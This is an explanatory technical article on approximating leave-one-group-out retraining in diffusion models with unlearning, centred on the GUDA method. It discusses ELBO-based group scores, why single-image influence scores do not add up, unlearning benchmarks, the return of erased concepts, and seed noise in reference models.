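# Approximating leave-one-group-out retraining in diffusion models

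## Diffusion models, groups of training data and the cost of leaving one out

Leave-one-group-out (LOGO) retraining measures what one group of training data contributed to a model. Researchers retrain the model without that group, keep everything else the same, and compare the two models. For image generators, a group is usually the images that share an artistic style or show one class of object. The method requires one training run per group, so researchers look for ways to approximate the comparison with less computation. The main candidate is unlearning, which briefly trains the finished model further so that it should behave as if the group's images had never been in its training set.

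In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion on 60 artistic styles, then gave it prompts like a request for an artwork of rabbits with "atmosphere, watercolor effect, atmospheric perspective". These three phrases describe a style called Blue Blooming, but "watercolor effect" also describes one called Cold Warm. Because of overlaps like this, some of the generated pictures visibly mixed several styles. Looking at such a picture does not show which training images it depends on. A more precise question is how likely the model would have been to generate the picture if Blue Blooming had been left out of training.

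### How a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise, and it learns to do so from pictures that the training program has deliberately spoiled. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that the work on group removal builds on. Write $x_0$ for a training image, as a list of pixel values, and $\epsilon$ for random Gaussian noise of the same size. The noised image at step $t$ is

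$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sigma_t\,\epsilon, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, on a schedule that the designer fixes in advance. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, and at the last one the factor in front of $x_0$ is about 0.006, so practically nothing of the picture remains. The formula gives the noisy picture at any step directly, without computing the steps in between.

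For each training example the program picks an image, a step $t$ and some noise $\epsilon$, all at random, and computes $x_t$. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights, receives $x_t$ and $t$ and outputs a prediction of the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, steps and noise:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

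The program then adjusts $\theta$ slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

Many training images, each with different noise added, could have produced the same noised image $x_t$. The prediction that minimizes this squared-error loss is the average of the noise over all those possibilities, as the monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives. Removing every image of one style therefore changes this average, most of all for noised images that could easily have come from that style.

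To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and the program subtracts part of the prediction and adds a little fresh noise. The next step does the same at a lower noise level. Early steps determine the overall layout, and later ones add fine detail.

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion, including how the model uses a prompt. A text encoder turns the prompt $c$ into a list of vectors. For each location in the image, cross-attention layers in the network compute a weight for each vector and mix the vectors in using those weights. The loss keeps its form, with $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$ in place of $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$. Rombach and colleagues also ran the whole process on a compressed version of the image, so in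 their models $x_0$ stands for the compressed image. They did this to reduce computation, because the strongest diffusion models that worked directly on pixels often took hundreds of GPU days to train.

The natural way to compare how well two models account for a picture is by the log-probability each gives it. Calculating this exactly takes a lot of computation because it covers every denoising path that could produce the picture. Researchers therefore use the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is practical to compute and never exceeds the true log-probability. To estimate it, they add noise to the picture at many different levels and, at each level, compare the model's denoising step with the step one would take knowing the clean picture. The smaller the total mismatch, the higher the ELBO. Murata and colleagues score a group by how far a picture's ELBO drops when the group is removed from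 the training data.

The training loss is a reweighted version of the same bound, with less weight on the steps where there is little noise to remove. Ho and colleagues chose the reweighting because it produced better images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it lowered the FID score (a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better) from 13.51 to 3.17. The exact bound gave slightly better likelihoods, so training optimizes nearly, but not exactly, the quantity used for scoring.

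### Groups, retraining and unlearning

Murata and colleagues divide the training set into $N$ groups, with each image in exactly one group. The full model trains on all $N$ groups. For each group, LOGO retraining produces another model, trained only on the retained data, meaning everything outside that group. This is the group's reference model, which papers often call the oracle. Separate groups are a simplification, because one picture can belong to an artist, a genre and an object class at once. Murata and colleagues leave overlapping groups to future work.

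Unlearning starts from the full model instead. *ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines data unlearning as fine-tuning a model, with fairly little computation, so that it behaves as though it had trained only on the remaining data. It distinguishes this from concept unlearning, which aims to stop a model from producing an abstract concept, such as nudity or violence, in response to a prompt. For example, a model retrained without Blue Blooming may still produce a watercolor effect because the Cold Warm images are still in its training set. Data unlearning aims to reproduce that model's behavior, whereas unlearning the concept of watercolor would aim to remove the effect altogether.

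With $N$ groups, LOGO retraining takes $N+1$ training runs, one for the full model and one for each group left out. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so treating each class as a group requires eleven models. Murata and colleagues report that this retraining takes about 207 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a data-center GPU. With 60 styles as the groups, retraining would take 61 runs. To keep the computation feasible, they retrained for only 16 of the styles and started each run from the existing Stable Diffusion weights.

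The cost of a training run varies enormously between models. *Asuka-FM* (2026), a paper on cheap pretraining, includes a table of estimates that ranges from its own model, with 0.21 billion parameters, to FLUX.1 [Dev], with 12 billion. The smaller model took 149 hours to train on one consumer graphics card, or about $49 of rented computing. Sixty-one such runs would cost about $3,000, which a university group could afford. FLUX.1 [Dev] took an estimated 100,000 GPU-hours or more, so sixty-one runs would exceed six million GPU-hours. Each set of reference models also covers only one division of the data, so anyone who has studied styles and then wants to study artists has to train a new set. Once trained, though, a set can be used for any number of pictures.

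### Why scores for single images do not add up

Existing methods can score individual training images without retraining, so an obvious shortcut is to score every Blue Blooming image and add up the scores. Influence functions, the classic example, calculate how the trained model would change if one image had very slightly less weight in the loss, then extrapolate linearly to zero weight.

The trouble lies in the straight line. Let $f$ be the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test image, $\hat\theta$ the weights after training on everything, and $\hat\theta_{-S}$ the weights after retraining without the group $S$. The true effect of removing the group is

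$$f(\hat\theta_{-S}) - f(\hat\theta).$$

This expression does not split into one term per image. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scores add up only because the approximation is linear; the effects of actual retraining are not additive in this way.

The gap is easiest to see when images are redundant. The data set has 400 images for each of the 60 styles. Removing one Blue Blooming image leaves 399 others that still train the network in the style, so that image's score may be close to zero. The 400 individual scores can therefore add up to very little, even though removing all 400 images takes the style out of the data altogether.

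Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that the problem arises even in linear regression, where retraining is a matter of solving one equation. Suppose the data contain $c$ identical copies of a point with leverage $h$, a measure of how strongly a point pulls the fitted line toward itself. Removing all the copies changes the prediction by

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-c\,h}$$

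times as much as removing one. This is always more than $c$. With ten copies and a leverage of 0.05, the group has 19 times the effect of a single copy, where addition would predict ten. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, in which removing two points together changes the prediction less than removing one of them alone. Even perfect scores for single points would therefore give the wrong total.

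In an image generator, groups also interact because they all train the same weights. When either Blue Blooming or Cold Warm is missing, the model can still learn what the two styles have in common from the other. The effect of removing a group therefore depends on what training data remains. Murata and colleagues do not assume that the scores of several groups add up either, and two similar styles could each score low even though removing both would change the model a great deal.

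The sums can still be useful for ranking groups. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) retrained logistic regression models after removing groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training data. The summed scores were often far off in size and mostly too small, but they put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Murata and colleagues cite this paper among their evidence that summing fails, but its findings are more favorable to summing than that suggests.

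Heo and colleagues got less favorable results in a harder test, which used groups of very similar examples and models up to the size of ResNet-9, a small neural network for images. The agreement between summed scores and retraining ranged from strong on handwritten digits to almost none on the harder combinations of data and model. Correcting for how pairs of examples interact raised the rank correlation by as much as 0.67, which suggests that interaction accounted for much of the error. These tests all used classifiers and regression models. Whether single-example scores can be combined to predict group effects in diffusion models is still open and needs its own test against retraining. On CIFAR-10, one method that averages single-image scores comes close to GUDA.

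### Who needs the answer

How much such errors matter depends on how the results are used. Someone debugging a model mostly needs to know which data to look at first, so a correct ranking is enough. Some researchers do retrain models, however. The experiments in *No Safe Dose* (2026), which trace unsafe images back to the training data, took 21 pretraining runs and about 2,581 GPU-hours. Eight of those runs only repeated two of the conditions with new random seeds.

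Paying contributors is more demanding, because the size of each share matters. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what a contributor adds to every possible combination of the others. The shares sum to the value of the whole, which makes the rule convenient for dividing money. LOGO scores don't necessarily do so. An exact Shapley calculation takes $2^n$ models for $n$ contributors, so ten contributors require 1,024 models, compared with eleven for LOGO retraining. Lu and colleagues reduce the computation by pruning the model and fine-tuning it instead of retraining.

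Scores are easiest to over-read when they are used to assess copyright. A high score for an artist's work would indicate that the model accounts for the generated picture less well without that work, but not whether the picture copies anything protected. Murata and colleagues give copyright assessment as one reason for their research, but warn that attribution methods could have unintended legal consequences in disputes over content.

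For all three uses, a substitute that takes less compute than retraining is useful only to the extent that its results agree with those of actual retraining. *GUDA* (Group Unlearning-based Data Attribution), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces each reference model with a copy of the full model after a short unlearning run for that group. Murata and colleagues also trained the reference models for the ten CIFAR-10 classes and the 16 styles, so they could check directly whether the unlearned models give the same ranking of groups as retraining.

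## Why a retrained model is the standard for judging unlearning

Murata and colleagues judge their unlearned models by whether they produce the same ranking of the groups as retrained models. Checking whether the removed style has disappeared from the model's pictures would be easier, but it measures something different because of how data unlearning is defined.

### The argument from the definition

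By Shi and colleagues' definition, an unlearned model should behave like one trained only on the retained data, and retraining produces such a model. Any difference in behavior between an unlearned model and a retrained one is therefore an unlearning error, unless it is small enough to arise by chance between two retrained models.

In symbols, let $D$ be the full training set, $G$ the removed group and $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure, which takes a data set and returns a model. The full model is $\mathcal{A}(D)$ and the reference model is $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus G)$. An unlearning procedure $\mathcal{U}$ starts from the full model, and should give

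$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),\,G) \approx \mathcal{A}(D \setminus G).$$

The same $\mathcal{A}$ appears on both sides, so the standard depends on the training procedure as well as the data. In the artistic-style experiments, the full model and the reference models all start from the existing Stable Diffusion weights, so a reference model for Blue Blooming lacks only the 400 fine-tuning images in that style. It keeps anything Stable Diffusion had already learned about similar art, and the group score measures what those 400 images added.

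The reference model also supplies a target loss for every image. Gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, adjusts the weights to raise the model's loss on the image being unlearned. The loss should rise only to the level it would have in a model that had never trained on that image, but nobody knows that level without retraining. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call this the problem of missing targets.

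They demonstrated it with ridge regression, a form of linear regression in which the data determine a single best solution. This makes it easy to compute the retrained model and track the distance to it. They fitted 100 data points with 400 coordinates each, then unlearned five of the points by combining gradient ascent on those five with ordinary training on the rest. The weights at first moved quickly toward the retrained solution, then went past it and kept going.

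The problem is worse in a neural network, because different images reach their targets at different times. When Georgiev and colleagues ran SCRUB, a popular unlearning algorithm, on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the classifier's behavior on many removed images came close to that of the retrained models and then drifted away while its behavior on others was still getting closer, so no single stopping point suited all the images.

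### Why erasing a concept is a different goal

Concept erasure has a simpler target than data unlearning. If a developer wants a model that cannot draw a certain celebrity, the ideal rate of recognizable portraits is zero, and the developer doesn't need a retrained model to know that. For data unlearning, the right rate is whatever a model trained without the removed images would produce, which may be well above zero.

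A model retrained without Blue Blooming, for instance, can still produce the watercolor effect it learned from Cold Warm. An eraser that blocks every picture with that effect succeeds at erasure but removes more than retraining would.

Overshooting can change how attribution ranks the groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a watercolor picture of rabbits has an ELBO of −1,000 under the full model. Retraining without Blue Blooming lowers this to −1,008, and retraining without Cold Warm lowers it to −1,012. The group scores are 8 and 12, so Cold Warm contributed more. Using erasers instead might lower the ELBO to −1,030 without Blue Blooming and to −1,020 without Cold Warm. The scores would then be 30 and 20, reversing the ranking. Those scores partly measure how forcefully each eraser acted, which has nothing to do with the training images.

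Measurements on classifiers show that this kind of overshooting is common. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reports results for removed examples that the original model had barely memorized, meaning that its predictions on them depended little on having trained on them. The original model classified all of them correctly. A model retrained without them still classified 73.6% correctly, because it had learned enough from other examples. Accuracy on these examples was 51.1% after unlearning with SalUn and 36.2% after training on random labels.

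Training on random labels leaves the model 37 percentage points away from the retrained model, further than the original model, which is 26 points away. Random labels would be the best of these methods if the goal were instead to make the model fail on the removed examples. SCRUB came closest to the retrained model on average, at 69.4%, but its results varied widely, with a reported spread of 18.5 points.

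Retraining can also change how a model handles the retained data. Georgiev and colleagues point out that when removed and retained examples resemble each other, the loss on the retained ones can rise after retraining, because the model has lost some of the examples that helped it with them. A model retrained without Blue Blooming, for example, might become slightly worse at Cold Warm. An unlearned model that performs exactly as before on all retained images would not reproduce this effect, even though most people would count its unchanged performance as a success.

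Some tests of unlearning avoid retrained models by measuring whether an observer can tell removed examples from examples the model never saw. U-LiRA, a strong test of this kind, uses the model's outputs to make the distinction. A model that answers at random passes this test because its outputs are equally useless on both kinds of example. Georgiev and colleagues call this catastrophic unlearning. Comparing the model with a retrained one exposes the problem, because the retrained model still produces useful outputs.

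The two goals also lead to different reference models. For removing a capability, the reference model is trained after filtering everything related to that capability out of the training data. A reference model for attribution leaves out only the specified group, even if similar images remain. Murata and colleagues note that unlearning methods designed for deletion are not designed to approximate this second model. When they replaced their own unlearning loss on CIFAR-10 with one from a concept-erasure method, the results agreed with retraining less often.

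### Comparing behavior across many training runs

The definition refers to how the model behaves. Comparing weights instead can be misleading, because two networks can have different weights and give identical outputs. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output for any image. A distance between weights would count this as a difference. Large models also have millions or billions of weights, and Georgiev and colleagues note that distributions are hard to compare in so many dimensions.

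Distance from the full model's weights is also a poor measure of how well unlearning worked. Georgiev and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers to copy the outputs of retrained models, a procedure called oracle matching. This took less than 5% of the computation of retraining and produced models that behaved much like retrained ones. They conclude that a model that behaves nearly like a retrained one lies close to the full model in weight space.

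Even for behavior, there is no single correct model to compare with. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so each run on the retained data gives a somewhat different model. The ideal target is the whole distribution of models that such runs would produce. Exact unlearning means that the unlearned models follow this same distribution. Since that is rarely achievable for neural networks, Georgiev and colleagues also give an approximate version. For every set $O$ of possible models, it requires

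$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), G) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus G) \in O] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the distributions are identical. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, unlearning can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely than retraining would, plus the small allowance $\delta$. The form comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a published result reveals about individual records. Here it limits how much more an observer could infer about the removed data from the unlearned model than from a retrained one.

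Nobody can check this inequality directly for a large network, because it covers every possible set of models. Georgiev and colleagues therefore measure a consequence of it, using outputs on particular images. For a given group, they train 100 models without it. They also train 100 models on all the data and unlearn the group from each. For each test image they record every model's margin, a number that expresses how strongly the classifier favors the correct label. They sort the margins into 20 bins and compare the two histograms:

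$$\mathrm{KLoM}(x) = \sum_{b=1}^{20} p_b(x)\,\log\frac{p_b(x)}{q_b(x)}.$$

Here $p_b(x)$ is the share of retrained models whose margin on image $x$ falls into bin $b$, and $q_b(x)$ is the same share for the unlearned models. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. KLoM stands for "KL divergence of margins". The score is zero when the histograms match. If a bin is empty in only one histogram, the program fills it with 0.00001 to avoid dividing by zero, which caps the score at about 12.

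Georgiev and colleagues compute the score separately for removed images, retained images and images that no model trained on. They report the 95th percentile as well as the average, because a method can do well on most images and fail badly on a few. By this measure, several earlier unlearning methods scored worse overall than the unchanged full model. Oracle matching did far better, although its results for the most difficult retained and unseen images still differed from those of retraining. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning partly undid the full model's overfitting to its training images.

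Oracle matching needs the outputs of retrained models, so it cannot replace retraining by itself. Georgiev and colleagues then predicted those outputs with a data attribution method and fine-tuned the model to match the predictions. GUDA does the reverse, using unlearning to estimate attribution. The most accurate predictions required training thousands of classifiers on random subsets of the data.

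For diffusion models, Dai and Gifford (2023), in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, also include randomness in the target. They define the influence of training data as how a generated picture would change if the model had never trained on that data. They measure this by running models trained with and without the data from the same starting noise and comparing the pictures. Their ideal model averages its noise predictions over training runs with different random choices and different subsets of the data, so the result does not depend on a single run.

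The full comparison is practical for small classifiers but much less so for image generators. One set of CIFAR-10 models took 207 hours, so a hundred sets would take roughly 20,000. Murata and colleagues instead trained one reference model per group, so their comparison still includes noise from the random seed.

The standard is also stricter for attribution than for privacy. Georgiev and colleagues observe that for privacy, the target can be almost any useful model that does not depend on the removed data, including one from a different training procedure. For attribution, if the reference model had a different architecture or trained for twice as long, the group score would mix the effect of those changes with the effect of the missing images.

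### Removed material can return

An unlearned model may behave like a retrained one and still contain traces of the removed data. One way to check is to train it further and see whether the removed material comes back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how, in language models, fine-tuning on harmless data tends to bring back the removed content in an unlearned model, whereas ideally it would not in a retrained one.

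In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in image generators. They applied seven concept erasers to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each resulting model on other images of the same general kind. In one experiment, they erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on pictures of different celebrities. In another, they erased automobiles, ships and birds. The table shows how often an automatic classifier recognized the erased person or object in images generated from prompts for that person or object.

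| Eraser | Celebrities, after erasure | Celebrities, after fine-tuning | Objects, after erasure | Objects, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

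In the most striking case, EraseDiff removed the celebrities completely, but they reappeared in more than two-thirds of the pictures after ordinary fine-tuning. In a version with ten erased celebrities, only 20 fine-tuning steps began to reverse the effect of MACE.

UCE was the most stable under fine-tuning. This may be because it changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network, and redirects a celebrity's name to something general like "a person". But a low rate after fine-tuning does not prove that the information is gone. The rest of the network is unchanged and may still be able to draw the face, even though the name no longer produces it.

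The main experiments had no retrained model for comparison, which matters more for the results on objects than for those on celebrities. A model that had never seen a particular actor could hardly learn that actor's face from pictures of other people, so the return of the celebrities is strong evidence that information about them had survived. But a model that had never seen an automobile might produce something that passes for one after further training on trucks.

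Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyze a simplified, linear diffusion model. They assume that the erased concept occupies certain directions in the space of images and that erasure has set the model's weights in those directions to zero. They prove that if the updates from later fine-tuning overlap with those directions at all, some of the weight returns. The proof applies equally to a model whose weights in those directions were zero for some other reason, so it shows how erased concepts can return but doesn't show that hidden traces are the cause.

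These tests all examined concept erasers, which do not aim to match a retrained model, so the traces may remain only because the match is poor. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by making small language models match a retrained model almost perfectly.

A bilingual model with 100 million parameters was trained on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a reference model of the same design was trained on the English text alone. The bilingual model was then fine-tuned to match the reference model's outputs on both languages. The KL divergence between the two fell close to zero, so by any test of behavior the bilingual model had unlearned Korean.

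Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the reference model learned it. They found the same result in a similar experiment that removed multiplication and division but retained addition and subtraction. The reference model let them rule out the explanation that Korean is simply quick to learn. Their test was harsher than that of Suriyakumar and colleagues, though, because the later training used the removed material itself.

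Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same reference outputs, and it relearned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. The copy that started from bilingual weights behaved nearly the same way but relearned Korean quickly, so the traces of the language came from its starting weights. Oracle matching in classifiers is consistent with this, because fine-tuning reaches the right behavior without moving far from the full model's weights.

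Lee and colleagues reduce the traces by partly overwriting the unlearned model's weights with random noise and then training the model to copy its outputs from before the noise was added. More noise makes relearning slower but requires more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained on filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computation. For attribution, this would cancel most of the benefit of unlearning, since GUDA's unlearning runs on CIFAR-10 take about one 120th as many training steps as retraining.

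### Why matching predictions is enough for attribution

The return of removed material is a serious problem for anyone who has promised to delete data, but attribution requires less of an unlearned model. A group score depends on the model only through the ELBO it assigns to a picture, and the ELBO depends only on the model's noise predictions for that picture. If these predictions equal the reference model's, the score is correct, whatever else the weights contain. Leftover information that changes the predictions also changes the score, and a comparison with the reference model can reveal the error. How the model would respond to further training does not affect the score, because the score is computed without any further training.

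Dai and Gifford similarly argued in 2023 that attribution needs only "temporary unlearning", which lasts long enough to measure an effect. Their method trains several diffusion models on different parts of the data and averages their noise predictions. To remove a group, they drop every model trained on it and average the rest.

This method has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the matched language model. The remaining models have never seen the removed group, so they retain no trace of it, but their behavior can still be a poor guide to what retraining would do. Dai and Gifford tested the method on seven classes of handwritten digits, using seven models. Each class was used to train three of the models, so removing a class left four. Removing the class that a generated digit belonged to turned it into a different digit 93% of the time, but removing some other class also did so 43%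 of the time.

Some of that 43% may be real influence, and some may come from averaging four models instead of seven. Dai and Gifford could not separate the two, and they say they have not ruled out overestimating influence. Retrained reference models would have provided the missing comparison. Complete deletion therefore does not guarantee accurate attribution, and a model can also behave much like a retrained one without the data having been deleted.

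The argument depends on the match holding for the pictures under study. GUDA scores pictures that the full model generated, so a close average match on other images would not be enough. Georgiev and colleagues found that their matched classifiers generalized well to most images they had not been fine-tuned on, but less well to the most difficult ones. A comparison with retraining should therefore use the kind of picture the method will score, as the GUDA experiments do.

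Murata and colleagues describe unlearning as a computational approximation, "not a certified deletion mechanism", and warn against using it where someone must be able to verify that data are gone. An artist who asks a company to delete a set of paintings from a model could not rely on a GUDA model, even if its group scores matched those from retraining exactly.

Certified deletion would require a proof that the unlearned models satisfy a condition like the inequality with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Such proofs exist for simple models such as regularized linear regression. Georgiev and colleagues report that, for large neural networks, methods with guarantees tend to reduce accuracy considerably or require major changes to the original training. GUDA has no formal bound on its approximation error, so the only way to measure the accuracy of its scores is to test them against retrained models.

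## Building the retrained reference models

Checking GUDA against retraining requires a set of retrained models. To build one, researchers must decide how to divide the data, how long to train, which weights to start from and how many times to repeat each run. Murata and colleagues built two sets, one for the object classes of CIFAR-10 and one for the styles in UnlearnCanvas, a collection of about 24,400 images for testing unlearning methods.

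| | CIFAR-10 | UnlearnCanvas |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 object classes | 60 styles, with reference models for 16 |
| Images per group | 5,000 | 400 |
| Share of the data in one group | 10% | about 1.7% |
| Starting weights | random | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Length of training | 2,400 epochs, in batches of 256 | 10,000 steps, in batches of 32 |
| Prompts | none | a subject and three style phrases |
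| Generated pictures to score | 2,048 | 320 |

Every style in UnlearnCanvas has 20 images of each of the same 20 subjects, so leaving out a style never removes a subject. For example, the reference model trained without Blue Blooming still trains on 1,180 pictures of rabbits in the other 59 styles, so Blue Blooming's group score mostly reflects the style.

The 16 styles are the first in alphabetical order, from Abstractionism to Defoliation. The reference models can identify only one of these 16 as the most influential style for a picture, even if one of the other 44 contributed more.

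### Choosing the groups

CIFAR-10 is already labeled by class, and the model trained on it uses no prompts. In a text-to-image model, removing a style's images from the training data also removes their prompts. The original UnlearnCanvas captions name the style, as in "A Dogs image in Abstractionism style", so it is hard to separate the effect of the missing images from the effect of the missing name.

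Murata and colleagues therefore replaced the names with descriptions. They used a vision-language model to list visual features in sample images, then kept five phrases for each style. They favored phrases that were frequent in the style and rare elsewhere, but up to 20 styles could share a phrase. For example, "watercolor effect" describes both Blue Blooming and Cold Warm, so it remains in the training prompts after either style is removed. The prompts for the test pictures use the same phrases with different wording and in a different order.

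Labels can also be wrong. To test this, Murata and colleagues moved 250 random images, or 5%, from each CIFAR-10 class to other classes, keeping every class at 5,000 images. They then retrained the reference models on the altered classes. The model "without cats" was therefore trained with 250 images of cats and without 250 images of other things. GUDA's Top-1 agreement, the share of pictures for which it ranks the same group as most influential as the reference models do, fell from 0.727 to 0.673.

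The other three methods in the test lost between 2.8 and 5.6 percentage points, and the order of the methods did not change. One of the three ranks classes only by how closely a picture resembles sample images from each class. A few wrong samples should hardly affect its rankings, yet it lost 5.6 points, so much of the drop probably comes from changes in the reference models' rankings. Some of those changes may be unrelated to the labels, because retraining a second time gives somewhat different models even with the same labels.

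Random mistakes are also a milder problem than real overlap between groups. If an artist's painting of a ship also belongs to a group for ships, it counts toward both groups' scores. Researchers can still leave out either group and retrain, but the two scores no longer describe separate contributions. Murata and colleagues did not test this case.

### Giving every model the same amount of training

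Leaving out a class makes the training set smaller, so training for the same number of epochs (passes through the data) takes fewer weight updates. One epoch takes about 196 updates with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and about 176 without one class. Over 2,400 epochs, the full model would get about 470,000 updates and each reference model about 422,000. The full model might then give a picture a higher ELBO partly because it had trained for longer, and the group score would include that difference as if the missing class had caused it.

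To prevent this, Murata and colleagues have the full model skip one randomly chosen class in each epoch. Each reference model skips the same class in every epoch. All models train on 45,000 images per epoch, and the comparison uses their weights from epoch 2,400.

This equalizes the number of updates but not how often each image is used. The full model trains on a given image in about nine epochs out of ten, or 2,160 times, while a reference model trains on each retained image 2,400 times. No schedule can equalize both, because the same number of updates on fewer images repeats each image more often. The extra repetition might slightly raise a reference model's ELBO for pictures that resemble the retained images, and so lower the group score.

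For the styles, every model trains for 10,000 steps regardless of how many images it has. The difference in repetition is much smaller there, at less than 2%, because one style is a small part of the data.

Training the full model more or less than the retrained models would change the size of a picture's scores but not their order. The full model's ELBO for the picture is the same whichever group is left out, so extra training of the full model would raise all the scores equally.

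The order can change if the reference models are trained differently. This could easily happen when the groups differ in size. If every model trained for the same number of epochs, the one without the largest group would get the fewest updates. Its ELBO might be lower for that reason alone, which would make the largest group look more influential than it is. CIFAR-10 and UnlearnCanvas avoid the problem because their groups are all the same size, but collections of artists' work usually would not.

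### Starting from scratch or from a checkpoint

The CIFAR-10 reference models start from random weights. A model that leaves out the horse class has never trained on images from that class, so its group score covers everything the class contributed.

The style reference models start from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights). Murata and colleagues fine-tune the network that predicts the noise and leave the text encoder and the image compressor unchanged. They describe the result as a practical proxy for full retraining. This is sensible because many people who adapt a large image model start from an existing checkpoint. However, the scores then measure only what the fine-tuning images added.

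A low score for Cubism, one of the 16 styles, might therefore mean only that its images added little to what Stable Diffusion had already learned. Cubist art could still have influenced the picture heavily. The score does not measure the contribution of a painter's work that was in the original pretraining data.

Comparing styles has the same difficulty. One style may score higher than another because its images influenced the picture more, or because the checkpoint had learned less about it in pretraining. To measure the influence of all the cubist art, researchers would have to find it in the pretraining data, remove it and repeat the pretraining.

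### Seed noise and the ceiling on agreement

The seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run. Models trained on the same data with different seeds differ, and this difference is called seed noise. When a picture's ELBO changes after retraining without a group, part of the change comes from removing the group and part from seed noise.

Murata and colleagues do not report training a second set of reference models with different seeds, so their results do not show how often two such sets would agree. They repeated one likelihood calculation with five seeds, but those seeds controlled random numbers in the calculation, not in the training.

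In the invented example of the watercolor rabbits, retraining without Blue Blooming gave the picture an ELBO of −1,008, and retraining without Cold Warm gave −1,012. Suppose these are averages over many seeds, and that individual runs vary around them with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 3. The difference between one run of each then has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.2, which is slightly more than the true gap of 4.

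Under these assumptions, one pair of reference models ranks the two styles correctly about 83% of the time. Two pairs with different seeds agree about 71% of the time, either because both are right or both are wrong. An approximation that behaved exactly like a fresh training run would also agree with a reference pair only about 71% of the time, even though it would have no error of its own.

The agreement between two reference sets is therefore a practical upper limit on how closely an approximation can be expected to match either one. If two sets gave the same top class for 75% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, GUDA's 72.7% agreement would be nearly as good as retraining. At 98%, most of GUDA's disagreements would come from errors in its approximation.

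A method can exceed this ceiling. In the example, a method that predicted the average over many seeds would match a single pair of reference models 83% of the time, more often than the pairs match each other. Unlearned models might also do somewhat better than a fresh run. They all start from the same full model, so some of its random peculiarities affect every group's score in the same way and cancel out in the ranking.

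The most direct remedy is to train several reference models per group and average their scores. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give this a formal basis. They treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and they define influence as a change in that distribution. Its simplest form, applied to a group $G$ and the ELBO, is

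$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{ELBO}(x;\,\mathcal{A}(D))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{ELBO}(x;\,\mathcal{A}(D\setminus G))\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over seeds, and $\mathcal{A}(D)$ and $\mathcal{A}(D\setminus G)$ are the models from training with and without the group. Averaging four runs per group halves the noise. In the example, this would raise the share of correct rankings from 83% to about 97%, at four times the cost.

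Averaging over retrained models can hide a change in how much their predictions vary. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. Detecting an effect like this requires more than one reference model per group.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that noise explains why attribution methods often fail to predict the effect of removing a single example. The effect is so small that it takes many training runs to detect, even if the method predicts it well. The effect of removing a whole group should be easier to measure. A CIFAR-10 class is a tenth of the data, but one style is less than a fiftieth of the fine-tuning data, so noise could be a larger problem for the styles. They worked with small regression and digit-recognition networks, so their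 results don't show how large the noise is in a diffusion model.

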